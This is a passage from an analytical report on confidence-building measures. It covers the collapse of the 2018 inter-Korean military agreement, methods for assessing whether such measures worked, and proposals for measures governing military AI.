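
Almost all of the difference comes from gun ports. The white paper mentions open ports and missing barrel covers as violations in a note under its list, but does not count them. Shin counted each case. His total would have been higher if he had counted each port, because his 3,400 cases involved about 6,900 ports. An open port breaks the agreement and could shorten the time a crew needs to fire, but a crew may also open one for maintenance. A total that gives an open port the same weight as a barrage is a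 very poor measure of danger.

The length of even the short list depends on what the ministry counts as one violation. Its 17 entries cover only 11 days. The shelling of 14 October 2022 has five entries, one for each place, while the shelling of 5 December has one entry for two places. Counting every place separately would give 20. Shin's figure of 110 artillery firings is harder to explain, since the white paper has only 14 entries for artillery fire and Sung's data include at most 20 violations other than open gun ports. Sung's 20 would match the ministry's 17 plus three days of shelling in January 2024. The North had publicly renounced the agreement by then, so it is debatable whether those days should be counted.

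The ministry also left some violence off its list. In September 2020 North Korean troops shot dead a South Korean official who had gone missing at sea. A military official said the agreement covered artillery but not small arms or shooting at a person, according to Asia Economy's *Ministry of National Defense*. Yet the list includes a guard-post shooting in May 2020, when the North fired four rounds, which the United Nations Command classed as small-arms fire.

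Sung says the South did not commit a single violation. United Nations Command, which judges both armies by the armistice and not by the 2018 agreement, has twice found fault with both sides. In the guard-post case, United Nations Command (2020) could not tell whether the North had fired by mistake, but found that both sides had broken the armistice, the South by firing back 32 minutes later. United Nations Command (2023) again faulted both after five North Korean drones crossed the border on 26 December 2022 and the South sent drones north. Two of the South's drones flew about 5 kilometres into the North, according to Asia Economy's *If the September 19 Inter-Korean Military Agreement is Abandoned*. That route lay inside the no-fly zone, so Sung's claim holds only if retaliation doesn't count as a violation.

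North Korea has complained mostly about exercises. Its state news agency, cited by TASS, counted more than 250 by the United States and South Korea in 2022. The agreement restricted exercises only in the border zones, and 38 North notes that the combined air and naval drills took place far from them. The North also complained about artillery fire close to the front. When it did so in December 2022, Seoul answered that the drill complied with the agreement. The firing range was 5 kilometres south of the demarcation line, at the edge of the ban. Dalton expected this kind of dispute, and shared pictures could have settled it, although the North may have been more interested in having a grievance than in resolving it.

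The South's official assessment changed with its government. Under Moon, the 2020 white paper found that the North "generally complies". The next one, published under the conservative president Yoon Suk Yeol, emphasised 15 violations in 2022, as Yang reports in *Defense White Paper*. The change was not just partisan, because all 15 violations came between October and December 2022, after only two in the previous four years. The total then jumped from 17 to nearly 3,600 over the next ten months, but mainly because the counting method changed, and the jump came just as Shin was arguing for suspending the agreement.

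### How the agreement collapsed

Yoon first threatened to suspend the agreement after the drone incursion of December 2022. North Korea then put a spy satellite into orbit late on 21 November 2023, in breach of UN Security Council resolutions. South Korea suspended the no-fly zones at 3 p.m. the next day and left the other clauses in place. It relied on a domestic law that lets the president suspend inter-Korean agreements for reasons such as national security, a power no president had used before. The North had already cut the military hotlines, so Seoul could give notice only through a public announcement.

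On 23 November the North renounced the whole agreement. Within days its soldiers were rebuilding guard posts and bringing heavy weapons into the DMZ. Its guards at Panmunjom, the meeting place on the border where both sides had disarmed, began carrying pistols. On 19 December the United Nations Command allowed South Korean guards there to carry guns too, but told both armies that a disarmed site was safer.

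The maritime buffer was the next part of the agreement to collapse. From 5 to 7 January 2024 the North fired about 350 artillery rounds into the sea. The South fired 400 on the first day but did not respond to the later firing. It then declared the maritime buffer finished, according to Daum's *South scraps maritime buffer zone after North fires artillery shells*. The South suspended the whole agreement on 4 June, after the North had floated nearly 1,000 balloons carrying rubbish and manure across the border. Seoul said that respecting even part of the agreement hindered its defence, according to an agency report carried by Space War.

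Shin called the first step "a proportional response". Foster-Carter thinks it looked more like a pretext, since Shin had promised at his confirmation hearing in September to end or suspend the agreement. Foster-Carter also considers the North's reaction entirely predictable. Seoul had some reason to recover aerial surveillance just as the North gained a satellite. But it suspended the clause that disadvantaged it most and expected the North to keep observing the limits on artillery. If the agreement was a balanced package, the North had little reason to do so.

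### Did ending it raise the risk?

At first sight, the record before the collapse is strong evidence that the agreement worked. The 2022 white paper counts 237 "local provocations" by the North from 2010 to 2018, or about 26 a year, and two from 2019 to 2022. Infiltrations fell from 27 to none. In 2021 the American and South Korean defence ministers said jointly that the agreement had helped prevent accidental clashes.

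These figures do not show how much the agreement contributed to the decline. The white paper gives one total for 2010 to 2018, so readers cannot tell when the decline began. The pandemic may also have contributed, because 209 of the 237 provocations happened at sea and North Korea's border closure in early 2020 may have kept more of its boats in port. The ministry also defines provocations narrowly. For 2022 it listed 15 violations of the agreement but counted only one provocation, the drone incursion, so it evidently excluded shells that landed in the buffer zones.

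The record after the agreement collapsed is also hard to interpret. The agreement had not restrained the North after relations soured, since the North shelled the buffer zones repeatedly in late 2022, while the agreement was fully in force. The suspension therefore may not explain the heavy shelling in early 2024.

Better evidence comes from the parts of the agreement that survived 2022. The dismantled guard posts stayed down and Panmunjom stayed unarmed through the worst months of shelling, but within weeks of the suspension guard posts were being rebuilt and guards at Panmunjom were armed again. The gun ports on the two islands near Yeonpyeong, closed after the agreement, were reported open again. The suspension was probably the immediate cause, given the timing and the North's announcement that it would restore everything it had halted. Foster-Carter points out that this was only a return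 to conditions before September 2018, but those conditions were worse, with more armed men at close range and more chances for an unexplained shot like the one in May 2020.

Suspending the agreement gave South Korea earlier warning of an artillery attack, which could be very valuable if the North ever plans one. But an accidental border clash seems more likely than a deliberate bombardment of Seoul, which would risk the destruction of Kim's government. On balance, the suspension probably raised the risk of war slightly, though someone who thinks a surprise attack plausible could reasonably conclude the opposite. 38 North calls many of the provisions symbolic, but it also describes a more stable border as the agreement's greatest value and says a replacement is unlikely soon.

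### Attempts to restore it

Lee Jae Myung became South Korea's president in June 2025. That August he promised to restore the agreement step by step and not to commit hostile acts against the North. The same month, South Korean troops fired warning shots at North Korean soldiers who had crossed the demarcation line. According to DW, the North did not return fire, but one of its senior generals accused the South of firing more than ten machine-gun rounds to raise tension deliberately.

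In February 2026 Seoul proposed to bring back the no-fly zone first, after South Korean civilians had flown drones into the North. Kim Yo-jong, Kim Jong Un's sister, had demanded that the South prevent any more flights. Five days after her demand, the unification minister, Chung Dong-young, announced the plan, as VOI's *South Korea Plans to Re-Activate No-Fly Zone* reports. The next day Kim Yo-jong said that the border with an "enemy state" must be solid, and she did not offer a matching zone in the North.

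A no-fly zone only on the southern side would bring back the surveillance problem without restricting the North. The defence ministry promised to compensate with other measures, according to New Kerala, but those would depend heavily on American aircraft. Financial News' *U.S. has not agreed to restoring inter-Korean no-fly zone* (2026) reports that the United States had not agreed to the plan by 24 February. A one-sided zone could still be a fairly convincing signal that the South does not plan to attack, because a government preparing an attack would want its drones near the front. Kemp's advice for unilateral concessions, to say in advance what response is expected, applies here.

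Lee's emphasis had shifted by 15 August 2026, when he gave a speech proposing talks on formally ending the Korean War but did not mention restoring the military agreement, according to Edaily's *李대통령 경축사, 919 군사합의 복원 빠지고…"전쟁 끝내자" 제안* (2026). In a message for the September anniversary of the Pyongyang summit, he acknowledged that dialogue between the two Koreas had stopped and placed his hopes in talks between the North and the United States.

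Three days after that message, on 21 September, an explosion in the DMZ injured three South Korean service members. Seoul blamed North Korean mines, and the United Nations Command found a violation of the armistice, according to Yi (2026), *President keeps NK dialogue push amid DMZ mine dispute*. Kim Yo-jong denied the charge. Lee said on 1 October that he would keep looking for practical ways to reduce military tension. A no-fly zone would not have prevented the blast, and investigators could establish how the mines got there much more easily with the North's help. When the Command asked the North for its account of the 2020 guard-post shooting, the North acknowledged the request but gave no formal answer.

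## How to assess a failed measure in a case study

Ten months after reporting 17 North Korean violations of the 2018 agreement, South Korean officials counted nearly 3,600, mostly because they had started counting open gun ports. An assessor who picks the counting rule after seeing the result can reach almost any verdict. Assessors can avoid this by making the main judgements in a fixed order, starting with the danger the measure should have reduced and leaving the outcome until late. The order below suits a study of one measure in one crisis. It needs only simple arithmetic, but the assessor must be willing to write down guesses that may later look foolish.

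### Name the risk and the chain of steps

The first step is to identify the route to war that the measure was meant to block. Wan's four routes to nuclear use are a practical checklist, because he also sorts measures by how they should work. He puts hotlines among the measures that strengthen restraint in a crisis, since they can give leaders more time to decide. Advance notice of missile tests belongs with the measures that prevent crises. A hotline has therefore worked if leaders use it effectively once a crisis has begun, but a test notice has failed if it arrives after the test has caused alarm.

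The route also shows which failures a measure could never have prevented. In 1979 a simulated Soviet missile attack got into the live American warning system. Officials reported it to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, who learned that it was false just before he called the president. A hotline to Moscow offers little protection against this kind of error, because Soviet leaders would have denied launching an attack whether or not they had launched one. The United States guards against it by having two different kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and ground radar, confirm an attack.

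Wan warns that the routes overlap, since a crisis also makes accidents and unauthorised launches more likely. An assessor should therefore name one main route and note any others. Wan does not weigh the drawbacks or unintended consequences of individual measures, so an assessor can use his lists to choose what to test, but not as evidence that any of the measures work.

The next job is to write out the theory of change as a chain in which any link could break. For an exercise notice it might run as follows:

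1. The host files an accurate notice in time.
2. The neighbour's analysts read it and believe it.
3. They lower their estimate of the chance of attack.
4. Their government decides not to mobilise.
5. The host sees no mobilisation and has no reason to react.

If a measure depends on five steps, and each works 80% of the time when the one before it has worked, the whole chain works about a third of the time. Writing out the steps stops the assessor from blaming the wrong people. For example, if the notice was accurate and the analysts believed it, but a minister mobilised anyway to please voters, better notices would not have helped.

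A device with several jobs may need a separate chain for each. Christian Ruhl, the risk analyst who proposed the text hotline, lists three jobs for hotlines in his review of the evidence: calming a crisis, keeping a war limited and ending it. For the last two, the equipment has to keep working while nuclear weapons explode. No nuclear war has tested whether it can, so even an excellent record in peacetime crises would be little evidence that it can.

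### Set the baseline and the standard before looking at the outcome

The baseline is the situation against which the assessor will measure change, such as the number of unexplained alerts in the five years before an agreement. The standard is the result that would count as success. The assessor should write down both, with the period, the sources and the counting rule, before anyone looks at how the crisis ended.

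The Vienna Document plainly failed in 2022 if the standard is preventing an invasion, but it may have succeeded if the standard is giving a usable warning before one. The second standard is closer to what the Stockholm negotiators wanted, but an assessor should take it from documents of the 1980s, not adopt it in 2022 to make the measure look successful. Knowing how a crisis ended can also bias an assessment, so a historian can give a colleague a file of documents that stops a week before the end and ask how well the measure seems to be working.

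A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a measure works, even though it is often the best-known fact about a case. Suppose a measure that works cuts the chance of war in a crisis from 10% to 6%, and an assessor initially thinks it equally likely that the measure works this well or does nothing. If the crisis ends in war, the assessor should lower the estimated chance that the measure works from 50% to about 38%. If it ends peacefully, the estimate should rise to only about 51%, because most crises would have ended peacefully without the measure.

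Judging a measure by its treaty's own targets is convenient, but those targets may be too easy to meet. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with international rules, but argue that this is often because governments write treaties that require little beyond what they would have done anyway. This selection effect matters a great deal for confidence-building measures because many are deliberately undemanding. India and Pakistan have never missed a January exchange of lists of nuclear facilities, but each government chooses what to put on its own list.

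Broader goals have the opposite fault of being too vague to measure. Helm and Sprinz (1999), who developed a way of scoring environmental agreements, give the example of the UN climate convention, which aims to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. They use what a perfect agreement would have achieved as the upper standard. That standard is too ambitious for a confidence-building measure, and a fairer comparison is the best version the parties could realistically have operated.

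### Separate compliance, behaviour and risk

An assessor should ask separately whether the parties carried out the measure, whether it changed anyone's behavior, and whether that change made war less likely. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. For instance, the rising number of returns under the Biological Weapons Convention shows that compliance has increased, but it does not show that governments have become more honest.

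Poor compliance also limits what we can learn from a case. In 1998 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre for exchanging data on missile launches, and in 2000 they signed a memorandum on how it would operate. Wan, writing in 2019, reported that they had taken no further steps to carry out the plan. This is a clear case of non-implementation, but it provides no evidence about whether shared launch data would have calmed a crisis.

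Risk is almost impossible to observe, so most studies need to measure something that the rules affect and that in turn affects the risk. Helm and Sprinz had the same problem with acid rain, because rules might change nothing, and lakes and forests recover slowly and for many reasons. They measured cuts in emissions, which follow fairly directly from the rules and affect the environment. Comparable quantities for a confidence-building measure include days of warning, hours until somebody answers a call, and the number of reservists a government calls up.

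Ruhl's review shows the uses and limits of careful counting. He coded the messages that Washington and Moscow exchanged over the hotline during the Six-Day War of 1967, all of which are now public.

| Type of message | Share | Number this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis management | 85.7% | 18 |
| Threats or escalation | 4.8% | 1 |
| Mixed or unclear | 9.5% | 2 |

The shares fit a total of 21 messages, one more than the twenty in Miller's account, so even the total seems to depend on what counts as a message. More importantly, the coding describes the messages' content, not their effects. A single threat could have undone the effect of 18 helpful messages. But a threat can also be useful, as Ruhl points out, because a rival can learn from it which actions look dangerous.

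Specialists who read the same messages disagree about their effect. Desmond Ball thought the tense exchange between Kosygin and Johnson on 10 June might have prevented a confrontation between the superpowers, while Miller thinks the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment. If two people coded each message independently, comparing their results would show how much the categories depend on the reader. To draw any conclusions about risk, the coders would also need to record what the recipient did next and what else it knew at the time.

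### Work out what would have happened anyway

To credit a measure with an effect, an assessor has to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would probably have happened without it. Helm and Sprinz show how much this can change a verdict. Between 1980 and 1993, European countries cut their emissions of sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, by 49%. Experts consulted for the study estimated that emissions would have fallen by 41% without the international agreement on sulphur. One reason is that Eastern European economies were collapsing and factories were closing. By that estimate, the agreement accounts for eight percentage points of the cut, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would credit it with all 49.

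Helm and Sprinz then ask how much of the possible improvement the agreement achieved. Their effectiveness score, *E*, is:

*E* = (actual − no measure) / (best attainable − no measure)

The score runs from 0, if the agreement made no difference, to 1, if it achieved everything possible. They calculated that full cooperation would have cut sulphur emissions by 62%, which gives a score of (49 − 41) / (62 − 41), or about 0.38. They report 0.39, presumably from unrounded figures. The agreement on nitrogen oxides scored 0.31, but they advise caution because that estimate depends on a single expert.

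The same formula can score a warning system. Suppose a government had 8 days' warning of an attack with a notification measure in place. The assessor thinks the government would have had 10 days without the measure and 20 days with the best attainable version. Then *E* = (8 − 10) / (20 − 10) = −0.2. Helm and Sprinz's scale runs from 0 to 1, but it must be extended below 0 to score measures that can do harm. This measure might have shortened the warning by two days because analysts who were ready to raise the alarm waited for the reply to a formal request.

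The 8 days are in principle on record, but the 10 is an estimate of something nobody observed. The table changes only that estimate and keeps the other two figures fixed.

| Estimated warning without the measure | Score |
|---|---|
| 6 days | 0.14 |
| 8 days | 0 |
| 10 days | −0.2 |
| 12 days | −0.5 |

An error of a few days in the estimate of how much warning there would have been without the measure can make a harmful measure appear helpful. The figure for the best attainable warning matters less. Raising it from 20 days to 30 changes the score from −0.2 to −0.1, but no plausible figure would make the score positive. Whether the measure helped or harmed depends entirely on how what happened compares with what would have happened without it, and the latter is the least certain number in the formula. Helm and Sprinz say that better counterfactuals are probably the most pressing improvement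 for any study of this kind.

*The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, 2003) lists five ways to estimate what would have happened without an agreement. An assessor can question experts, simulate governments' decisions, work out what each government would have found worthwhile on its own, use conditions before the agreement as a baseline, or isolate the agreement's effect statistically. The statistical method needs many comparable cases, which are rare for military crises. Conditions before the agreement can mislead if something else changed at the same time, as happened with the pandemic in Korea.

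Expert judgement is often the only practical choice. For the sulphur study, researchers in ten countries interviewed officials, environmental campaigners and academics separately, and compared their answers with those of an expert who knew the whole regime. A study of a military measure could question retired officers from both sides and some outsiders. It should publish the spread of their answers as well as the average. If three experts estimate 7, 10 and 13 days without the measure, the average gives a score of −0.2, but the individual estimates give scores from 0.08 to −0.71. The measure therefore probably reduced warning time, but may have increased it slightly.

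Comparing two versions of a measure is safer than comparing one version with no measure. If one version gives 8 days' warning and another gives 11 in the same situation, the second gives three more days, whatever would have happened with no measure. Hovi and colleagues make a similar point about changes to an agreement's rules. The direction of change can still be correct if an error affects both estimates about equally.

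For hotlines, the counterfactual has changed greatly over time. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington depended on a messenger to take its telegrams to the Western Union office, and Khrushchev once replied to Kennedy over Radio Moscow because diplomatic channels were too slow. A direct line was an obvious improvement. Ruhl thinks a hotline adds less speed in peacetime than it once did, because leaders can now reach each other by mobile phone. In a nuclear war, however, ordinary networks might fail, and a hotline that survived could be the only link left. A single score for "the hotline" would average these very different situations.

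Better relations can also make a measure look successful when it had no effect. Governments often set up a hotline when their relations are improving, and the same improvement makes them more likely to settle their next dispute peacefully, even if the hotline contributed nothing.

### Test the rival explanations

A counterfactual estimate needs support from evidence about how events unfolded. Process tracing provides that support by testing rival explanations against particular pieces of evidence, often in the order events happened. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests, which differ in how much an assessor learns from finding the evidence and from not finding it.

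A **straw in the wind** makes an explanation slightly more or less likely without confirming it or ruling it out. A **hoop test** looks for evidence that must exist if the explanation is right. Failing the test rules out the explanation, but many wrong explanations also pass. A **smoking gun** is evidence that would be very hard to explain any other way. Finding it confirms the explanation, while failing to find it weakens the explanation only modestly, because such evidence usually can't be found even when the explanation is right. A **doubly decisive** test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others.

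Bennett notes in *Process Tracing with Bayes* (2014) that these tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, the rules for revising a belief as evidence arrives. The invented probabilities below illustrate this, with each row starting from a 50% belief in the explanation.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the explanation is right | Chance if it is wrong | Belief after finding it | Belief after not finding it |
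|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 99% | 5% |

Passing a hoop test supports an explanation only slightly more than passing a straw-in-the-wind test, although it often feels much more impressive. Collier advises against treating the four types of test rigidly, because the same fact can belong to different tests depending on how the assessor words the explanation and what else is known. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, warns that evaluators rarely have doubly decisive evidence.

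### Apply the tests to February 2022

The Vienna Document's part in the events before Russia's invasion of Ukraine has three competing explanations: the document was poorly designed, it was misused, or it worked as a warning because Russia's refusals revealed something about its intentions in time for others to act.

| Evidence | Poor design | Misuse | Worked as a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus said its exercise with Russia was too small to report | Some support | Some support | Little bearing |
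| Russia refused Latvian inspectors, citing Covid-19 | Slightly against | Some support | Some support |
| Russia did not answer Ukraine's formal question | Strongly against | Slightly against | Some support |
| Ukraine completed the procedure six days before the attack | Against | Little bearing | Passes a hoop test |
| Washington was already publishing troop estimates | Little bearing | Little bearing | Reduces the document's own share |

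Poor design fails a hoop test as the main explanation. If it were the main explanation, the rules would have allowed Russia to leave Ukraine's question unanswered, but they required a reply within 48 hours. Poor design could still explain smaller problems, such as the threshold that Belarus relied on.

Poor design is a different possible explanation, and it is reasonable to criticize rules that carry no penalty for silence. If the test is whether the rules lacked such a penalty, this explanation passes easily, because the procedure contained nothing stronger than a meeting. But almost any voluntary measure would meet the same test, including those that governments observe, so the result is weak evidence of why Russia stayed silent.

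Misuse has more support, though less than Russia's conduct might suggest. The pandemic excuse is only a straw in the wind, because many other states had also stopped hosting inspectors. An order telling officials to cite Covid-19 to hide preparations for an attack would be a smoking gun. Russia's failure to answer the question counts slightly against misuse, since a government using the document to deceive would more likely have sent a reassuring reply with false dates and troop numbers. Russia's claims that the troops were exercising were certainly deceptive, but it made them in public, not through the notification system.

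The claim that the document worked as a warning requires that a signal arrived in time and that it changed what governments believed or did. The first part passes its hoop test, because Russia turned the Latvians away in January and had missed both meetings by 18 February. The second is much harder to establish. An intelligence assessment that raised its estimate of the chance of invasion because Russia had ignored Ukraine's request would be a smoking gun. Such assessments usually stay secret for decades, so not having one weakens the claim only a little. An assessment that gave the ignored request as its only reason, written by officials who had not seen the satellite pictures, would be close to doubly decisive.

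An analyst can also exaggerate the strength of the signal by counting the same decision several times. Russia refused an inspection, ignored a request and missed two meetings. Suppose that each act is twice as likely from a government planning an attack as from one that is merely resentful. If the four acts were independent, they would raise an even chance of attack to 94%. But if Russia decided once, in January, to stop cooperating, the four acts are one piece of evidence and raise the chance only to 67%. The right figure is probably somewhere between, because Russia could have changed its mind before each meeting.

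On this evidence, the document probably worked as a warning, but only in that it produced a timely signal. Its effect on decisions remains unproven. Misuse is possible but secondary, and poor design explains the least. The warning is also compatible with non-implementation, since the refusal to carry out the rules was itself the signal. Collier allows for such cases in a note added in 2019, citing work by Sherry Zaks showing that rival explanations need not exclude one another. An assessor who accepts only one explanation would miss the link between the warning and the non-implementation.

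### Record side effects and missing evidence

A measure can score well on the chosen scale and still be harmful overall. Hovi and colleagues report that Oran Young, a leading scholar of international regimes, criticised the effectiveness score for regimes partly for this reason. The score leaves out side effects and does not show who gains and who loses. Hovi and colleagues defend keeping it simple, but agree that researchers should consider adding other effects once the basic measurements improve.

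Until then, the practical solution is to list the measure's other effects separately from the score. For a military measure, the list should cover any intelligence the other side gained, any surveillance or readiness that one side gave up, bolder behaviour by commanders, and negotiations that the measure displaced or made easier. Each entry needs evidence and an estimate of what would have happened without the measure. For example, the targets that South Korea's drones could no longer see count as a loss only where no other sensor could cover them.

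A measure's successes are harder to find than its side effects. A call that clears up a misunderstanding in ten minutes leaves no crisis for historians to study, and the governments may not want to admit that they were alarmed. Ruhl notes that there is no public official list of the times the Washington–Moscow hotline has been used. Declassification doesn't solve the problem, because governments choose what to release.

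Secrecy can also make false success stories hard to disprove. By one account, the Soviet Union used the hotline on 28 December 1984 to tell Washington about a stray missile that seemed to be heading for Hamburg before it crashed in Finland. This would be an excellent example of a hotline preventing disaster, but the story seems to come from a British tabloid, and Ruhl gives it little weight. He is equally cautious about failures. There is no known use of the hotline during the NATO exercise that alarmed Moscow in 1983, but that does not prove that nobody used it.

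The choice of cases can make a measure look better or worse than it is. Ruhl criticises one explanation of how hotlines build trust because its proponents seem to have picked cases in which the two sides cooperated. Their examples can show how a hotline might have helped, but not how often hotlines help. Lists of unanswered calls to Beijing have the opposite bias, since journalists report the calls that fail in a crisis and rarely the routine ones that go through. For a fairer sample, an assessor could list all dangerous encounters in a period, including those that did not escalate, and then check in which of them anybody used the hotline.

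An assessor can also state how much hidden evidence would change the verdict. Suppose a hotline has one documented failure, and the assessor judges that the failure did as much harm as ten ordinary successes would do good. If the hotline has operated for 50 years, one unseen success every five years would offset the failure. Readers can then judge whether that rate is plausible.

### What experiments can add

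Wargames let researchers run the same crisis with and without a hotline, which historical cases don't allow. Ruhl proposes simulating a nuclear crisis and randomly assigning teams to have either a working direct line or a lost connection. If the games were otherwise identical and teams with a working line escalated less often over many games, the line would be the likely reason. Ruhl knew of no experiment that had done this.

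Researchers have run similar games on other questions, so the approach is feasible.

| Study | What the players faced | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| War on the Rocks | The shooting down of an aircraft | Whether it was a drone or had a crew |
| CSIS | A crisis between nuclear powers | What players knew about the rival's use of AI |
| Schneider and colleagues | A crisis involving cyber and nuclear weapons | Conditions related to new technology |

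In the experiment described in War on the Rocks, the players' scenarios differed only in the type of aircraft, and using drones could lead to less escalation. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports games from early 2023 that randomly assigned players with at least ten years' experience in national security. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) drew on 580 players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, but they describe their design as quasi-experimental, which usually means that assignment was not fully random. Hotlines were more central to an exercise in Geneva in February 2026, where diplomats, policy experts and technologists worked through a scenario together. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) describes the exercise. Such an event can reveal unforeseen problems, but a single session with no comparison group can't measure a hotline's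 effect.

A proper test would have to be large. If 30% of simulated crises escalate without a hotline and 20% escalate with one, researchers would need about 290 crises in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With ten players in each crisis, that is roughly 5,900 people. A game with 580 players would produce only 58 crises, which is far too few. Ruhl estimates that a game for 100 to 200 people costs $25,000 to $50,000, or about $250 a person, so the full test would cost around $1.5 million. Using pairs of players instead of teams would cut the cost by four fifths but make the game somewhat less realistic.

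A third group whose rivals can choose not to answer would also be useful, because games in which every call goes through would overstate the value of a line to Beijing. No game can reproduce the fear of a real nuclear war, and players who risk nothing may escalate too readily or not readily enough. Ruhl replies that all evidence about human behaviour, including evidence from Cold War crises, is hard to apply to new situations. His point is fair, but it supports using games alongside historical cases rather than in place of them.

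### Repair, replace, suspend or keep

The assessment should end in a decision based on what went wrong. A low score alone is not enough to make that decision, because a weak measure may require few resources and a fairly effective one may have a serious side effect.

| Finding | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The chain is sound but one link broke | Repair that link | India did not use its hotline after the BrahMos launch, so add a duty to report accidental launches at once |
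| The measure addresses the wrong route | Replace it, or add one that fits | Use independent sensors against false alarms instead of relying on a hotline |
| One part does more harm than good | Suspend that part, if the rest can survive | South Korea's suspension of the no-fly zones |
| The benefit is small or uncertain and the cost is low | Keep it | The yearly exchange of nuclear lists between India and Pakistan |

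Assessing the suspension of a measure requires a separate counterfactual. Before suspending the no-fly zones, Seoul should have compared the surveillance it would regain with everything the North was likely to abandon in response. A government should also decide in advance what would lead it to restore the measure, or a temporary suspension can easily become permanent.

Repairing a measure is the wrong choice if it failed because a government was unwilling to take part, as Russia was in 2022. The other states in the Vienna Document still have reason to keep it, since they continue to exchange data with each other and a future refusal could again serve as a warning.

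Sometimes an assessor cannot tell whether a measure helps or harms. Ruhl gives an illustrative calculation for making hotlines sturdy enough to survive a nuclear war. He assumes a 1% chance of nuclear war each year and a 20% chance that such a war grows from one million deaths to one billion. If a sturdier line cut that 20% to 19.98%, it would save about 2,000 lives a year on average. But if leaders already fighting a limited war took more risks because they trusted the line, and this raised the chance to 20.02%, about 2,000 more people would die a year on average. Ruhl is unsure which way the effect runs. A technical project to strengthen the lines might cost $10 million, several times as much as the experiment described above, so he recommends first finding out whether hotlines work and why China doesn't answer them.

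## Confidence-building measures for military AI

No confidence-building measure designed for military AI has yet been through a crisis, so an assessor can write down the steps by which each measure is supposed to work, and the way it is most likely to fail, before seeing any results. Armed forces use AI to sift intelligence, recommend targets, steer vehicles and defend computer networks. Specialists worry mostly that a system will do something its owner did not intend and that a rival will think the act was ordered.

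Something similar may already have happened. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, relays a CNN report about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East during the US-Iran conflict. An American intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot for a routine assessment, which wrongly stated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the assessment and realised it was baseless. CNN had four sources, but the Pentagon declined to comment and Huxiu gives conflicting dates. If the story is true, a chatbot's mistake nearly caused an armed confrontation, even though no autonomous weapon was involved.

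### Where the proposals came from

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence specialists, drew up an influential early list of confidence-building measures for military AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, borrowing heavily from the Cold War. Their "autonomous incidents agreement" would set rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft like those the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement set for warships. They also suggested marking autonomous systems, keeping them out of some areas, publicising how armed forces test AI, and maintaining strict human control over nuclear launches.

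UNIDIR began its own project in 2022 under the researcher Ioana Puscas. She first set out the risks, including technical failure, miscalculation and the spread of the technology, and then turned to measures. This order is sensible because a measure against faulty software does little to stop a leader from misjudging a rival.

OpenAI and a security laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop in January 2023. Its proceedings, by Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues, discuss six measures: crisis hotlines, sharing incident reports, published descriptions of AI systems, labels for AI-generated content, joint testing and exercises, and shared data for evaluating models. Companies could carry out several of these without waiting for governments. This is an important difference from measures for tanks and missiles, because companies often know more than defence ministries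 about how AI models behave.

Governments have mostly produced general principles. More than 50 have endorsed a US-led political declaration from 2023 on responsible military use of AI, but China and Russia have not. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026 that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). China says it wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, but a foreign ministry spokesman said in September that China would also keep talking to Washington, Xinhua reported.

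### No equivalent of 9,000 troops

Miotto's proposal to extend the Vienna Document to military AI would be hard to apply because AI has no unit comparable to troops or tanks. The document requires a state to give notice of an exercise once it involves 9,000 troops or 250 tanks. Governments could count uncrewed vehicles, but a pilot or software can fly the same drone, so the count wouldn't show how many vehicles software controls. An army could also copy a program from one drone to a thousand overnight. Counting computing power would mainly measure civilian data centres. For years, Russia kept its declared exercises just below 13,000 troops, the level at which a state must invite observers. A government could avoid an AI threshold even more easily, because it could dispute what to count.

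Two parts of the Vienna Document do not need a threshold. Under the Chapter III procedure, a government could ask why a rival's uncrewed boats had started to behave differently. The document also requires states to show foreign officers any new type of major weapon within a year of deploying it. Visitors could see how an autonomous vehicle behaved that day, but not how it would behave after the next software update. An army that updated its software every month would change it 12 times between yearly declarations.

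Inspectors could partly solve this by recording a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the software that changes if anyone alters the software. By comparing fingerprints later, they could learn whether the software had changed but not why, and ordinary repairs would cause most of the mismatches. Governments would also have to give foreign inspectors access to the computers inside their weapons. Nobody has tried such inspections, so their failure is only a prediction, but it is based on the well-established fact that armed forces often change their software.

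### Promises of human control

A government's declaration that only people can decide to use nuclear weapons is meant to reassure its rival. If the rival believes the declaration, it should have less fear of a launch by machine and less reason to strike early in a crisis.

The second step is the weakest. A government that had automated its launch system could make the same promise, and nobody would check it, just as nobody checks declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention. The promise is also vague, because "control" could mean that a president takes an hour to weigh the evidence or that an officer has 90 seconds to approve a computer's recommendation. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants the United States and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise both could use the phrase to justify very different amounts of autonomy.

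A government's promise to keep humans in control of nuclear use is probably true, because leaders have their own strong motive for not letting a machine start a nuclear war. A rival therefore risks little by believing it. The promise can also help officials at home who oppose automating more of the launch process. But governments act as if these promises constrain them. A February 2023 draft of the American-led declaration included human control over nuclear use, and the version that governments endorsed that November left it out.

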